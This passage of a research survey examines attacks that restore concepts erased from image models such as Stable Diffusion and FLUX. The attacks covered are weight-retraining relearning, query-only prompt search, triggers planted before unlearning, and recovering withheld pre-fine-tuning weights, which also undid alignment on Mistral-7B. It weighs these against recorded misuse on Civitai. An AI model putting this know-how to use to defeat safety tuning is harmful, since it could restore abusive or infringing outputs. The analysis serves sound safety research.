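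For FLUX, the same formula applies to the predicted velocity instead of the noise. Tae and colleagues tested both kinds of model with 50 prompts per artist, and counted a picture if a classifier ranked the artist among its three most likely answers. Each table cell gives the share of pictures counted before and after the attack. EraseAnything is an unlearning method designed for FLUX, and ConceptPrune deletes selected neurons.

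| Unlearning method | Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh, FLUX.1 | Picasso, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Picasso, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 4% → 36% | 0% → 12% | 6% → 84% | 12% → 44% |
| EraseAnything | 12% → 76% | 2% → 36% | 16% → 96% | 12% → 90% |
| ConceptPrune | 12% → 34% | 14% → 18% | 26% → 76% | 10% → 86% |

The attack restored Picasso's style far more often than Van Gogh's, especially on FLUX.1. Part of the difference may come from the classifier, which never ranked the correct artist first for either painter on images from the original FLUX.1. A low score after the attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attack failed to restore the style the model produced before unlearning.

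Concept Score Relearning beat the four rival attacks in 10 of these 12 settings. The two exceptions were both for Van Gogh after Erased Stable Diffusion, and in each the difference was one picture out of 50.

A success here is weaker evidence about the unlearning than a success by DiMRA would be. The pictures and the targets both come from a model that still has the concept, so the attack might be teaching the unlearned model the style from scratch. Running the attack on a model never trained on Picassos would show how much of the 84% or 96% depends on what the unlearning left behind. In any case, this attacker, like TRACER's, already has a model that can produce Picassos.

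### What the attacks cost

Most of these papers report how long their attacks took, but on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Attack | Graphics card | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | RTX A6000 | 39 minutes per Van Gogh prompt, 31 per object prompt |
| RECORD | H100 | 4 minutes for an 8-token prompt, 31 for 64 tokens |
| Concept Score Relearning | A100 | About 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 5 on FLUX.1 |
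| BEAP | Not applicable | 32.1 queries per starting prompt on average |

UnlearnDiffAtk takes 39 minutes per Van Gogh prompt, so 50 prompts would occupy the graphics card for more than 32 hours. Concept Score Relearning takes 2.4 minutes and only has to be run once, after which the attacker can write ordinary prompts. An attacker who can change the weights and wants many pictures therefore has little reason to search for prompts.

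Training needs more memory, though. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack trains the whole denoising network, which takes about 14 GB by the earlier estimate. Keeping the original network loaded as well adds 2 to 3 GB. For FLUX.1, Tae and colleagues trained only the 2.5 billion weights in the attention layers, about a fifth of the network. They also computed the original model's predictions in advance and then unloaded it. At 16 bytes for each trained weight and 2 for each of the others, training takes roughly 59 GB before intermediate results. That is more memory than any gaming card has, but an attacker can rent a suitable data-centre card by the hour, and the job takes five minutes.

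BEAP takes the attacker very little time. At one picture a second, 100 queries would take under two minutes, plus the time for the language model and the detectors.

### Attacking through queries alone

The attacker in *Erased but Exploitable* knows which concept the developer removed and starts from an ordinary prompt for it. A language model rewrites the prompt, detectors score the resulting pictures, and the language model uses the scores to write the next batch of prompts. The attacker also uses a separately downloaded text encoder to find related words. The search stops when a picture passes every test, or after 100 queries.

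Komaei Koma and colleagues ran their main test on nudity, with five unlearning methods. BEAP succeeded for 97.8% of the starting prompts on average, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had access to the weights. A detector not used in the search judged the final images, so BEAP could not have reached this figure just by exploiting its own detectors' mistakes.

The gap is still hard to interpret, because BEAP's figure is the chance of at least one success in up to 100 tries. If the draws are independent, a 4% chance per picture gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The unlearned models also produced the concept 27% of the time on average with the plain prompts and no attack. Giving simple rewordings the same number of tries would show how much the guided search adds.

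The success rates were also much lower when a picture had to show the concept, match the original request and look good. By that standard, BEAP averaged 53% and UnlearnDiffAtk 19%. The stricter test favours BEAP because, of the two, only BEAP optimises for those extra qualities.

A smaller experiment used golf balls. After a method called Receler had removed them, none of 50 ordinary prompts produced a golf ball that the classifier recognised, but BEAP succeeded for 92% of them. The paper didn't run UnlearnDiffAtk on this object. After Unified Concept Editing, 88% of the ordinary prompts still worked, whereas in the Concept Inversion experiments Unified Concept Editing had cut golf balls to 0.2%. Those experiments used the single prompt "a photo of a golf ball", while the later ones used 50 longer prompts that a language model wrote. The two models may also have differed, but an unlearning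 method that blocks a plain request can fail on a more elaborate one, even without an attacker.

### Static and adaptive attackers

Mansi and colleagues describe a static attacker who prepares prompts without knowledge of the unlearned model. This group of attacks includes Ring-A-Bell, which needs only a public text encoder, and MMA-Diffusion, which tries out its prompts on a substitute model. The adaptive attacker knows the architecture, weights and unlearning procedure. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk represent this attacker in the experiments.

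The adaptive attacks often did worse than the static one, contrary to what one would expect. On models unlearned with MACE, the static attack MMA-Diffusion recovered the removed concept, nudity, in 37.7% of attempts, while the adaptive attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 14.6% and 17.6%. MMA-Diffusion beat both on 7 of the 11 weight-changing methods in the comparison, counting the two versions of TRuST, the paper's own method, separately.

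Part of the difference between the attacks' results comes from their prompts, since each attack has its own set. The original model drew the concept for 97% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but only 80% of UnlearnDiffAtk's. The prompts can't explain P4D's poor result, because the original model drew the concept for 99% of them.

The experiments also test a weaker attacker than the definition describes. The adaptive attacker is supposed to know the unlearning procedure, but neither P4D nor UnlearnDiffAtk uses that knowledge. TRuST identifies and changes a small set of neurons in the cross-attention layers. An attacker who knew this could try to repair those neurons or look for inputs that avoid them. An attack designed for TRuST would therefore be a better test of the adaptive attacker than these two general-purpose attacks.

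The paper separately tests an attacker who trains the released model on 349 pictures of the removed concept. The share of generated pictures showing the concept rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%, but the training lasted just 30 steps. DiMRA needed about 400 steps to reverse Erased Stable Diffusion without any pictures of the removed concept, and Concept Score Relearning runs for 500 steps on Stable Diffusion.

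### Triggers planted before unlearning

All the attackers so far start with a model that has already been unlearned. Braun and colleagues study an attacker who alters the model before unlearning. This attacker expects that somebody will later remove a certain concept, and trains the model to draw that concept in response to a secret trigger as well, such as a meaningless string of letters. A well-meaning developer then downloads the model, unlearns the concept by name and publishes the result. If the trigger still works, the attacker can generate the concept just by typing the trigger.

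The paper tries this with different kinds of early access:

- With no access to the weights, the attacker publishes pictures of the concept with the trigger in their captions, and hopes that a developer trains on them.
- With access to the text encoder, the attacker makes the trigger produce nearly the same vectors as the concept's name.
- With access to the denoising network, the attacker changes either the cross-attention layers alone or layers throughout the network. The paper calls the second of these the deep variant.

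The object experiments tested six unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using CIFAR-10 classes as concepts. The deep variant produced the removed object in 71.6% of pictures on average and 94.4% at most. The classifier has ten classes, so chance would give 10%. Poisoned data alone averaged 59% and reached 92.7% against one method.

The trigger in the text encoder failed against most methods because a denoising network that has unlearned "bird" will also block any trigger that produces nearly the same vectors as that name. It succeeded only against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder instead of the denoising network. Against AdvUnlearn it worked 82.8% of the time, better than the deep variant.

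How realistic this is depends on where the developer's model comes from. Someone who unlearns a concept from a stranger's checkpoint has no easy way to rule out a trigger. For a developer who trained the model, only the data attack is relevant, and the experiment poisoned 1% of the training pictures. In a dataset of millions, that share would be tens of thousands of pictures, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in. A defender can also look for tampering. In a test with celebrities' faces, Braun and colleagues found that an existing detection tool could separate prompts with the trigger from clean ones fairly well by monitoring the model's internal activity.

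The usual access field cannot describe this attacker, who may have full access for a while and then only query access. A threat model should specify how much access the attacker has, when they have it, and whether the developer trusts the model that the unlearning started from.

### What a failed attack proves

In principle, more access can only help. Someone who holds the weights can run BEAP on their own copy, so every query-only attack is also open to them. If $R(a)$ is the recovery rate of attack $a$, and the attackers have the same time and tools, then

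$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{white-box}} R(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \,\in\, \text{query-only}} R(a).$$

The inequality compares the best possible attack at each level of access. UnlearnDiffAtk is only one of the attacks on the left, and it isn't guaranteed to beat every attack on the right. Each measured recovery rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with that access could achieve. A high rate shows that the unlearning fails against that attacker, but a low rate might only mean that the experimenters picked a poor attack.

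An attack without access to the model can recover an erased concept more often than one with access. In the comparison by Mansi and colleagues, P4D recovered the concept from SalUn only 1.3% of the time, which alone would make SalUn look almost perfect. UnlearnDiffAtk, with much the same access as P4D, recovered it 32% of the time, and Ring-A-Bell recovered it 21% of the time without any access to the model. When Tae and colleagues tested an art style on unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ring-A-Bell recovered Picasso's style in 70% to 78% of pictures, depending on the unlearning method, while UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 40% to 68%.

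Even a single attack can give very different results in different hands. Three papers ran UnlearnDiffAtk on models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed the Van Gogh style:

| Experimenters | Without the attack | With UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 16% | 76% |
| Tae and colleagues | 4% | 8% |
| Beerens and colleagues | 3.4% | 5.4% |

The lowest figure comes from the test without a fixed seed, which also used a different classifier. The other two figures come from tests with the same classifier, the same three-guess rule and 50 prompts each, yet they differ by 68 points. Those tests used different prompts and possibly different unlearned models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues were also presenting their own attack, while the others used it as a baseline for something new. This probably matters because researchers tend to spend more effort on getting their own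 method to work. The same caution applies when researchers choose the attacks used to test their own defence.

A method that resists prompt attacks can still fail against an attacker who trains the weights. In tests by Beerens and colleagues, Scissorhands was the most resistant method for objects, and no prompt attack on it recovered a removed object in more than 8.6% of pictures. But in an earlier experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues, further training on unrelated objects almost completely reversed Scissorhands' unlearning.

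### Whether white-box tests are realistic

Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that earlier attacks "do not assume a realistic threat model". Some require the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have, and others require knowledge of the service's text encoder. Many also produce nonsense prompts that a simple filter could catch. In their test, a gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 26% of BEAP's. It also flagged 51% of the benchmark's original prompts, so a service that relied on it would reject many ordinary requests.

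The criticism is fair for hosted models, but BEAP's own setting is not entirely realistic either. Its experiments ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the safety filter off, and its threat model leaves out services that slow down or block a customer after repeated attempts. A company hosting an unlearned model would probably keep a filter and might notice someone sending dozens of variations on a forbidden request.

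Anyone who downloads a released checkpoint has white-box access to it, so the criticism that white-box attacks assume unrealistic access doesn't apply in this case. The attacker can also use nonsense prompts, because they can run the model on their own computer without a prompt filter.

Beerens and colleagues accept that white-box attacks are of limited use to outsiders attacking a closed model, but defend them as auditing tools. A developer checking an unlearned model has its weights and may as well use them. Mansi and colleagues add that a developer can't assume the weights will stay private, given the risk of breaches, insiders and reverse engineering.

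The auditing argument justifies running white-box attacks, but not relying on them alone. An auditor who had used only UnlearnDiffAtk would have missed many of the failures that BEAP found with queries alone. Since the auditor can run both kinds, it makes sense to report the highest recovery rate any attack reaches, along with the time and number of tries each attack had.

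## Checking whether the original model is public too

Someone who wants a Van Gogh picture from an unlearned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 could train that copy until the style returns. They could also download the original model from Hugging Face and type the prompt. The download takes minutes, requires no auxiliary set, and gives them the style as the model originally learned it.

The main objection to the threat model of Yuan and colleagues is that the original model may be public too. They cite Stable Diffusion 1.4 to show that attackers can get a model's parameters, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 is itself an original model. The example shows that developers publish weights, but not that any developer publishes unlearned weights and withholds the original ones. The art-style experiment has the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues had already released the model it starts from, with the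 Van Gogh style intact.

### What an attack gains in each case

The force of the objection depends on which of the two models the public can download.

| What is public | What an attack gains | Published attacks that remain | Attacks that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Little, except knowledge of what the developer removed | All of them | None |
| Only the unlearned model | The concept, in a model that otherwise won't draw it | Concept Inversion, UnlearnDiffAtk, BEAP, prepared prompts, DiMRA with pictures from elsewhere | Concept Score Relearning, TRACER, P4D, RECORD |
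| Neither, because the company hosts both | Pictures of the concept from a service, for as long as the service allows it | BEAP, prepared prompts, triggers planted in the training data | Every attack that needs the weights |

When the original and unlearned models are both public, an attacker has little reason to reverse the unlearning. One exception is when the developer improved the model in other ways after unlearning, since reversing the unlearning would then give the attacker both the concept and the improvements. If the original is public and the unlearned version is available only through a website, the attacker can use the original instead.

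When only the unlearned model is public, the attacker can't use any method that reads the original's weights or copies its outputs. Another public model can't always take the original's place. Tae and colleagues' Concept Score Relearning compares two models' predictions for the same noisy latent, so both models must use the same latent space. Black Forest Labs reports in *FLUX.2* (2025) that it retrained the latent space from scratch for its second generation of models. FLUX.1 therefore couldn't serve as the reference model for this attack on FLUX.2.

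The objection still partly applies in this case. Many public models can imitate Van Gogh's style, and an attacker with enough of his paintings could train the unlearned model on them directly. DiMRA is more useful than these options only if the attacker wants this particular model's abilities and either can't get pictures of the concept or doesn't know which concept is missing.

When the company hosts both models, most attackers can only send prompts. For example, customers use the model in Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) through an API. But Black Forest Labs also licenses FLUX weights to businesses that want to fine-tune them and run the result on their own infrastructure. A dishonest employee at such a business would have white-box access to weights that the public can't download.

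A company may also host one model and publish a closely related one, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2 Pro and FLUX.2 Dev. An attacker could then download the public model, use its gradients to search for prompts, and try those prompts on the hosted model. This would be a prepared-prompt attack with an unusually good substitute model.

### Three replies to the objection

One reply is that Stable Diffusion stands in for models whose originals are withheld. Outside researchers can't compare an unlearned model with an original they don't have, so they need a public pair to experiment on. This is reasonable as long as the simulated attacker never uses the original. The CIFAR-10 attack with test photographs meets that condition, but the Van Gogh attack doesn't, because the original model generated its auxiliary pictures. A reader can check any other experiment by listing the files that the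 attack loads. If the original is among them, the result is weak evidence about a model whose original is withheld.

Another reply is that an attack can reveal whom or what the developer chose to remove. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* defends TRACER this way. TRACER needs the original weights, so this reply works only where both models are public. A paper can't also use the stand-in argument to defend the same attack, because that argument works only where the original is withheld.

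The remaining reply is that recovery tests whether the unlearning removed anything. Yuan and colleagues mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask to have their personal information deleted. If a developer responds to such a request by unlearning, the person may want to know whether the new weights still contain the information. That question remains even if the old weights are available, although their availability may make the answer less useful to the person.

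For experiments on Stable Diffusion, this is the strongest of the replies because it requires no assumption about what a real attacker would bother to do. It also supports a narrower conclusion. If DiMRA restores the Van Gogh style, the unlearning method has failed this test, but that doesn't show that publishing the unlearned model gave anyone a new way to imitate Van Gogh. Showing that would require a case where a developer trained a model against certain outputs, published it, and withheld the earlier version.

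### Real releases with withheld originals

At least one Black Forest Labs release fits this description, and another partly fits. The company trained against generating sexual images of children and intimate images of people who hadn't consented.

The partial fit is FLUX.1 Kontext Dev, an image-editing model with 12 billion weights. Its training started from a FLUX.1 text-to-image checkpoint and included adversarial training and classifier-based filtering to prevent these images (Batifol, Diagne et al., 2025, *FLUX.1 Kontext*). According to NVIDIA, which offers the model on its platform, the developers did several rounds of targeted fine-tuning to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts", and outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of the Dev and Pro versions along the way. Black Forest Labs then published the weights of the final Dev version and offered Pro only through its API.

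An attacker who downloads Kontext Dev doesn't get the checkpoints from before its safety training, but can get FLUX.1 Dev, which is closely related to the starting model and has been public since August 2024. Kontext uses the same frozen FLUX autoencoder, so the two models should share a latent space, and Concept Score Relearning might work with FLUX.1 Dev as the reference. It might also work poorly, because Batifol and colleagues trained Kontext Dev only to edit pictures, and its responses to text alone may have changed. Tae and colleagues didn't test this combination.

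FLUX.2 Dev is a clearer example. Black Forest Labs derived it from a "FLUX.2 base model" that is not among the releases in its announcement. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, describes the steps before release:

1. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data.
2. It fine-tuned the model in several rounds, partly by "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model".
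3. Outside testers tried to get the forbidden images with text prompts and uploaded pictures.
4. The company did further safety fine-tuning in response, which produced the Dev model.
5. The testers tried about 2,800 prompts on the proposed release, and the company then approved it.

The European Open Source AI Index lists the same download page for the base weights and the weights meant for users, which also suggests that no earlier version is public. The company may have withheld the base model for commercial reasons as much as for safety, but the attacker has the same access either way.

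Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities in the company's five released FLUX.2 models by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. If an earlier checkpoint produced 100 forbidden images in the test, the released model would produce between 2 and 23. An attacker who reversed the fine-tuning would therefore gain a model that produces forbidden images more readily than the public one.

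These tests covered prompts and uploaded pictures, not changes to the weights. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". It still expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computation needed for such an attack. That may be right, but the tests did not include an attacker like the one Yuan and colleagues describe.

The Van Gogh results don't settle the question for Black Forest Labs' model, because the UnlearnCanvas model had trained on many Van Gogh pictures before the style was unlearned, whereas Black Forest Labs filtered its data before training. If the filter worked well, the base model had learned little directly about the unwanted images, and reversing the fine-tuning would mostly restore its ability to combine other things it had learned. A low recovery rate would then be largely due to the filter.

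Training all 32 billion weights of FLUX.2 Dev would take about 512 GB of memory by the earlier estimate, so an attacker would probably train an adapter instead. Yuan and colleagues didn't test DiMRA with adapters.

### What "base" means on a model's page

A model labelled "base" may already have had safety training. In *FLUX 2 klein 4B base*, the hosting site Replicate calls that model the "raw, pre-fine-tuned version" and says it comes before the safety modifications. If this were correct, both the original and the safety-trained version of this small model would be public.

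However, the developer's card for the same model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, lists safety measures taken before release. Black Forest Labs also says that outside testers examined five models, including the two Klein Base models, and that all five had fewer vulnerabilities than earlier checkpoints. The company knows how it trained the model, so its account is more credible than a description on a hosting site.

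In this family, "base" only means undistilled. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) uses the word the same way, offering a base model for fine-tuning and a distilled one for speed. Anyone writing a threat model should look for a statement of what training came before the release, because the name alone doesn't show whether the original is public.

### Recovering weights from before fine-tuning

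Even if the original model's weights are withheld, an attacker can sometimes calculate them from several fine-tuned versions of the model, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024).

Their method, Spectral DeTuning, depends on how adapters work. The change that an adapter makes to a layer has low rank, meaning that it affects the layer's behaviour along only a few directions. Suppose a developer makes $n$ versions of a withheld model with different adapters, merges each adapter into the weights, and publishes the results. For any one layer, the published weights are

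$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \text{rank}(M_i) \le r, \qquad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

where $W$ is the original weight matrix and $M_i$ is the change made by adapter $i$. The attacker sees only the matrices $W'_i$ and looks for a shared $W$ that explains all of them:

$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i)\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \text{rank}(M_i)\le r.$$

The program solves this separately for each layer:

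1. It takes the average of the published matrices as a first guess at $W$.
2. It subtracts the guess from each published matrix and keeps only the $r$ strongest components of the difference. This gives an estimate of each adapter.
3. It subtracts the estimated adapters from the published matrices and averages the results to get a better guess at $W$.
4. It repeats the previous two steps until the guess stops improving. It begins with a smaller rank than $r$ and raises it whenever progress stalls, which makes the calculation faster and more accurate.

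The attacker needs no pictures or prompts and never has to run the model. They don't need to know the adapters' ranks either, because the program can estimate these from the differences between pairs of versions. But one version isn't enough, since subtracting any low-rank matrix from it would give an equally good fit. With two versions, there are still many ways to divide their difference between the two adapters.

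Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five adapters that users had published on Civitai. They generated pictures from 100 captions with the true original and with the recovered model, and measured how different the pictures looked on a scale called LPIPS, where 0 means identical. The recovered model scored 0.009, so it was the same as the original for practical purposes. A single fine-tuned version scored 0.514, and averaging the five versions gave 0.482.

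The method also worked on Mistral-7B, a language model. Horwitz and colleagues needed eight versions to undo fine-tuning that aligned the model with human preferences. Recovering the weights took under five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* lists Spectral DeTuning among attacks that typically assume the attacker knows the removed concept, but Spectral DeTuning doesn't use that knowledge. If it worked on unlearned models, it would restore every removed concept at once, putting the attacker in the same position as someone who had downloaded the original.

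However, the published versions must all start from the withheld model itself. Hugging Face lists 19 fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2 Dev, but users made these from the released weights, so the method could at best recover those same weights. The five FLUX.2 models from Black Forest Labs don't help either, because weight matrices don't match across their three sizes and no more than two models share a size.

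The changes must also have low rank. Horwitz and colleagues leave recovery from fully fine-tuned models as an open problem, which they call probably the hardest case. Many unlearning methods train whole layers without this restriction. Unified Concept Editing may be more exposed, because the rank of its change to each layer is at most the number of concept vectors to remove. An attacker with several versions edited this way from one original might therefore be able to recover that original, but Horwitz and colleagues don't test any unlearning method.

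The developer most exposed to the attack would be one who sells several versions of a withheld model, each with a different artist removed by an adapter. Horwitz and colleagues know of no defence, and suggest looking for a training method that would force the attacker to collect an impractical number of versions. A simpler option for this developer is to remove every unwanted style first and make all the versions from the unlearned model. The attack would then recover the unlearned weights that the versions share, instead of the original weights.

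## Weighing the assumptions against known misuse

Researchers have counted tens of thousands of altered image models that users share for purposes the hosting sites prohibit. The studies below show that many people change released models and give some idea of what they start with and how widely the results spread, but none records anyone undoing unlearning.

### What people post on Civitai and Pixiv

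Zheng and colleagues motivate *OPSD-Erase* by citing three studies of image-sharing sites as evidence that misuse is "already substantial". In the largest, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected Civitai's records of 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models from late November 2022 to December 2024. Civitai gives every image a rating loosely based on film ratings. The share it rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

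Those ratings come partly from automatic classifiers, which wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Women outnumbered men by about six to one in a sample of the images, so these errors could inflate the ratings. Wagner and Cetinic counted every picture in that sample above the mildest rating as not safe for work. If they did the same for the main figures, the 80% includes some fairly tame pictures.

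*Civiverse* (Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) had already reported a similar trend in 6,546,165 Civitai images. The share rose from about 55% in October 2023 to 59% in January and 73% in April 2024. Because most of the rise came within three months, it may partly reflect a change in how Civitai rated pictures. The two studies don't confirm each other independently, because they use the same site's ratings for the same months.

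Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, has required users to label AI-generated work since late October 2022. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected records of 15.2 million artworks from January 2022 to early January 2024, including 2.48 million with the AI label. The monthly share of adult works rose from about 20% to over 30% after AI pictures arrived, and by December 2023 more than half of the adult works were AI-generated.

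Pixiv allows adult pictures, so a rise in them isn't misuse in itself. Style imitation is closer to what unlearning is meant to prevent. In May 2023, after complaints from artists, Pixiv banned the use of AI to emulate a particular creator's style. The ban suggests that imitation had become a real grievance, but it doesn't show how common imitation was.

All three studies count pictures, and a picture's rating doesn't show whether anyone had tried to remove the concept from the model that made it. In most cases, probably nobody had. Most of the ten most downloaded standalone models on Civitai derive from Stable Diffusion, whose early versions relied on a removable filter to block unsafe pictures, so people using those versions had no unlearning to defeat.

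Civitai's records of models are more useful for a threat model. Of the 231,252 models, 221,304 were adapters, which people typically make by training on their own pictures. Zheng and colleagues exclude further training from their threat model, yet much of the misuse they cite took place on a site that exists mainly to share models made that way.

### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged as depicting celebrities. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic used a separate flag for models of real people and counted 33,804 adapters in January 2025, or 15% of all adapters. Because the two counts are close, a large error in either is less likely.

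The number was growing quickly. Makers added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024, and uploads had jumped in August, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand and found that 96% depicted women. Some people in the celebrity category were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they can't say what people did with the models they downloaded.

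The people who made these models trained them on pictures of the person they wanted to depict. They look more like an attacker who fine-tunes on the concept itself, a case several papers exclude as too easy, than like the attacker of Yuan and colleagues. Excluding that case is reasonable in a test of unlearning, but it leaves out the form of misuse with the most evidence.

Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite Hawkins and colleagues, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet), and one other source. Hawkins and colleagues did not measure this and note that such material usually circulates in more restricted settings, so the claim depends on the other two sources.

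Hawkins and colleagues cite figures published by Thorn, a child-protection organisation whose safety principles Civitai has adopted. Thorn reported that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month.

### How often misusers face a safeguard

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied a wider range of misuse, using data up to 31 May 2026. They searched eight model-sharing sites with keywords drawn from the sites' own rules, then used a language model to classify whether each description advertised a prohibited or restricted use. They found 23,947 models advertised for such uses, from 7,372 developers. About 76% were for sexual content and 38% for infringing intellectual property; some were for both. The total includes separate versions and copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models is lower.

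Only 935 of these models were for depicting real people, against some 34,000 in the earlier studies. This is probably partly because Civitai banned such models in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). The keyword search would also miss models whose makers avoid obvious words. Such counts depend heavily on the search. *Video Deepfake Abuse* used different terms and found over 29,000 suspect models on Civitai and Hugging Face, but cautions that a match doesn't confirm what a model is for.

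Wang and colleagues also checked which models came with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a removable filter. Of the 1,141 complete checkpoints, 45 did, and eight of those had instructions for turning it off. These eight are the clearest examples of a defeated safeguard in any of the studies.

A small test suggests why misusers rarely need to do more than that. Wang and colleagues ran 34 harmful prompts through 170 of the altered models and 18 of their base models, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the altered models averaged 3.42 on prompts for the use they advertised. The alterations raised the scores, but the base models already produced a fair amount of what the prompts asked for.

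People who can start from a model that still generates the unwanted concepts have little reason to attack one that has unlearned them. We therefore can't infer from the lack of recorded attacks on unlearning what people would do if most developers unlearned these concepts before release.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that research on attacks assumes too much sophistication. In their view, actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences that researchers propose. In slides for a conference in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence:

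- They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients.
- A security company gave them data from its detector of phishing websites, which had been unsure about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were simply unlike the detector's training data. Among a few of the others, they found tricks that people have known for decades.
- In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first. The number of queries was therefore a poor guide to the time an attack took.
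- Of 88 papers on such attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

They conclude that threat models should include the attacker's costs, including human effort. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. They acknowledge in their slides that they "cannot prove" that real attackers don't compute gradients. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues describe a similar gap between research and practice. Researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system.

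The argument applies only partly to released image models. A phishing detector runs on a company's servers, where an attacker can't read its weights. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical because a real attacker has no access to the gradients. Someone who downloads an image model does have that access. Fine-tuning is the simple tactic for these models, since thousands of Civitai users have trained adapters, which involves computing gradients even if the software hides the calculation.

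The point about effort is harder to answer, because a real attacker takes the easiest route. For most concepts, that means using a model that never had the concept removed, or an adapter trained on pictures of it. Few people would run DiMRA, or spend half an hour of computing on each prompt with UnlearnDiffAtk, if either of those would work.

### One skilled person and many downloads

An attack that is too expensive for most people can still matter if one person carries it out and shares the result. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models from only 2,804 uploaders, one of whom uploaded 975. The models averaged about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Some people downloaded many models, so there were fewer downloaders than downloads, but downloaders almost certainly far outnumber the people who made the models.

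The same could happen with an unlearned model. Suppose that $M$ people are able to reverse the unlearning, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of doing so and sharing the result. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

If $M$ is 2,804 and $p$ is one in a thousand, the probability is about 94%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a developer shouldn't judge the risk by what a typical user would do. The threat model should assume the budget of the most capable person likely to share the result.

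That person could publish a whole retrained checkpoint or just an adapter. Someone who used Concept Inversion could publish the vector for the new word, a small file of a kind that Civitai already hosts as "textual inversion". Everyone else would only need to know how to download and load a file. Sometimes they would not need even that, because Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the altered models available through two companies that run models for their customers. A customer with query-only access can therefore benefit from changes someone else made to the weights.

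Removing shared models from hosting sites has had mixed results. The news site 404 Media called Civitai's ban on models of real people a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography, but Wagner and Cetinic cite a later report by the same site that about 5,000 such models had moved to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but were still available through an archive site. Their abstract describes these as 12% of all the models in the study, but they are 12% of the 8,318 on the archive and about 4% of the total.

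Stricter rules can also lead people to copy models. The archive site gained an unusually large number of models in April 2025, 79% of them on the day after Civitai tightened its content rules.

The argument from sharing is weaker for concepts that few people want. Many people might look for a model that could again imitate a famous painter's style, but perhaps only a handful would care about a little-known illustrator's. They could probably find enough of the illustrator's pictures to train an adapter, and wouldn't need anyone to reverse the unlearning.

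### The test in data-protection law

European law asks a question much like the one a threat model answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. If a model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood of each of these events must be insignificant:

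- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person. The two conditions roughly match white-box and query-only access, so a developer who has tested only prompts has probably covered only the query-only condition. Authorities judge each model separately, and a developer can offer evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks.

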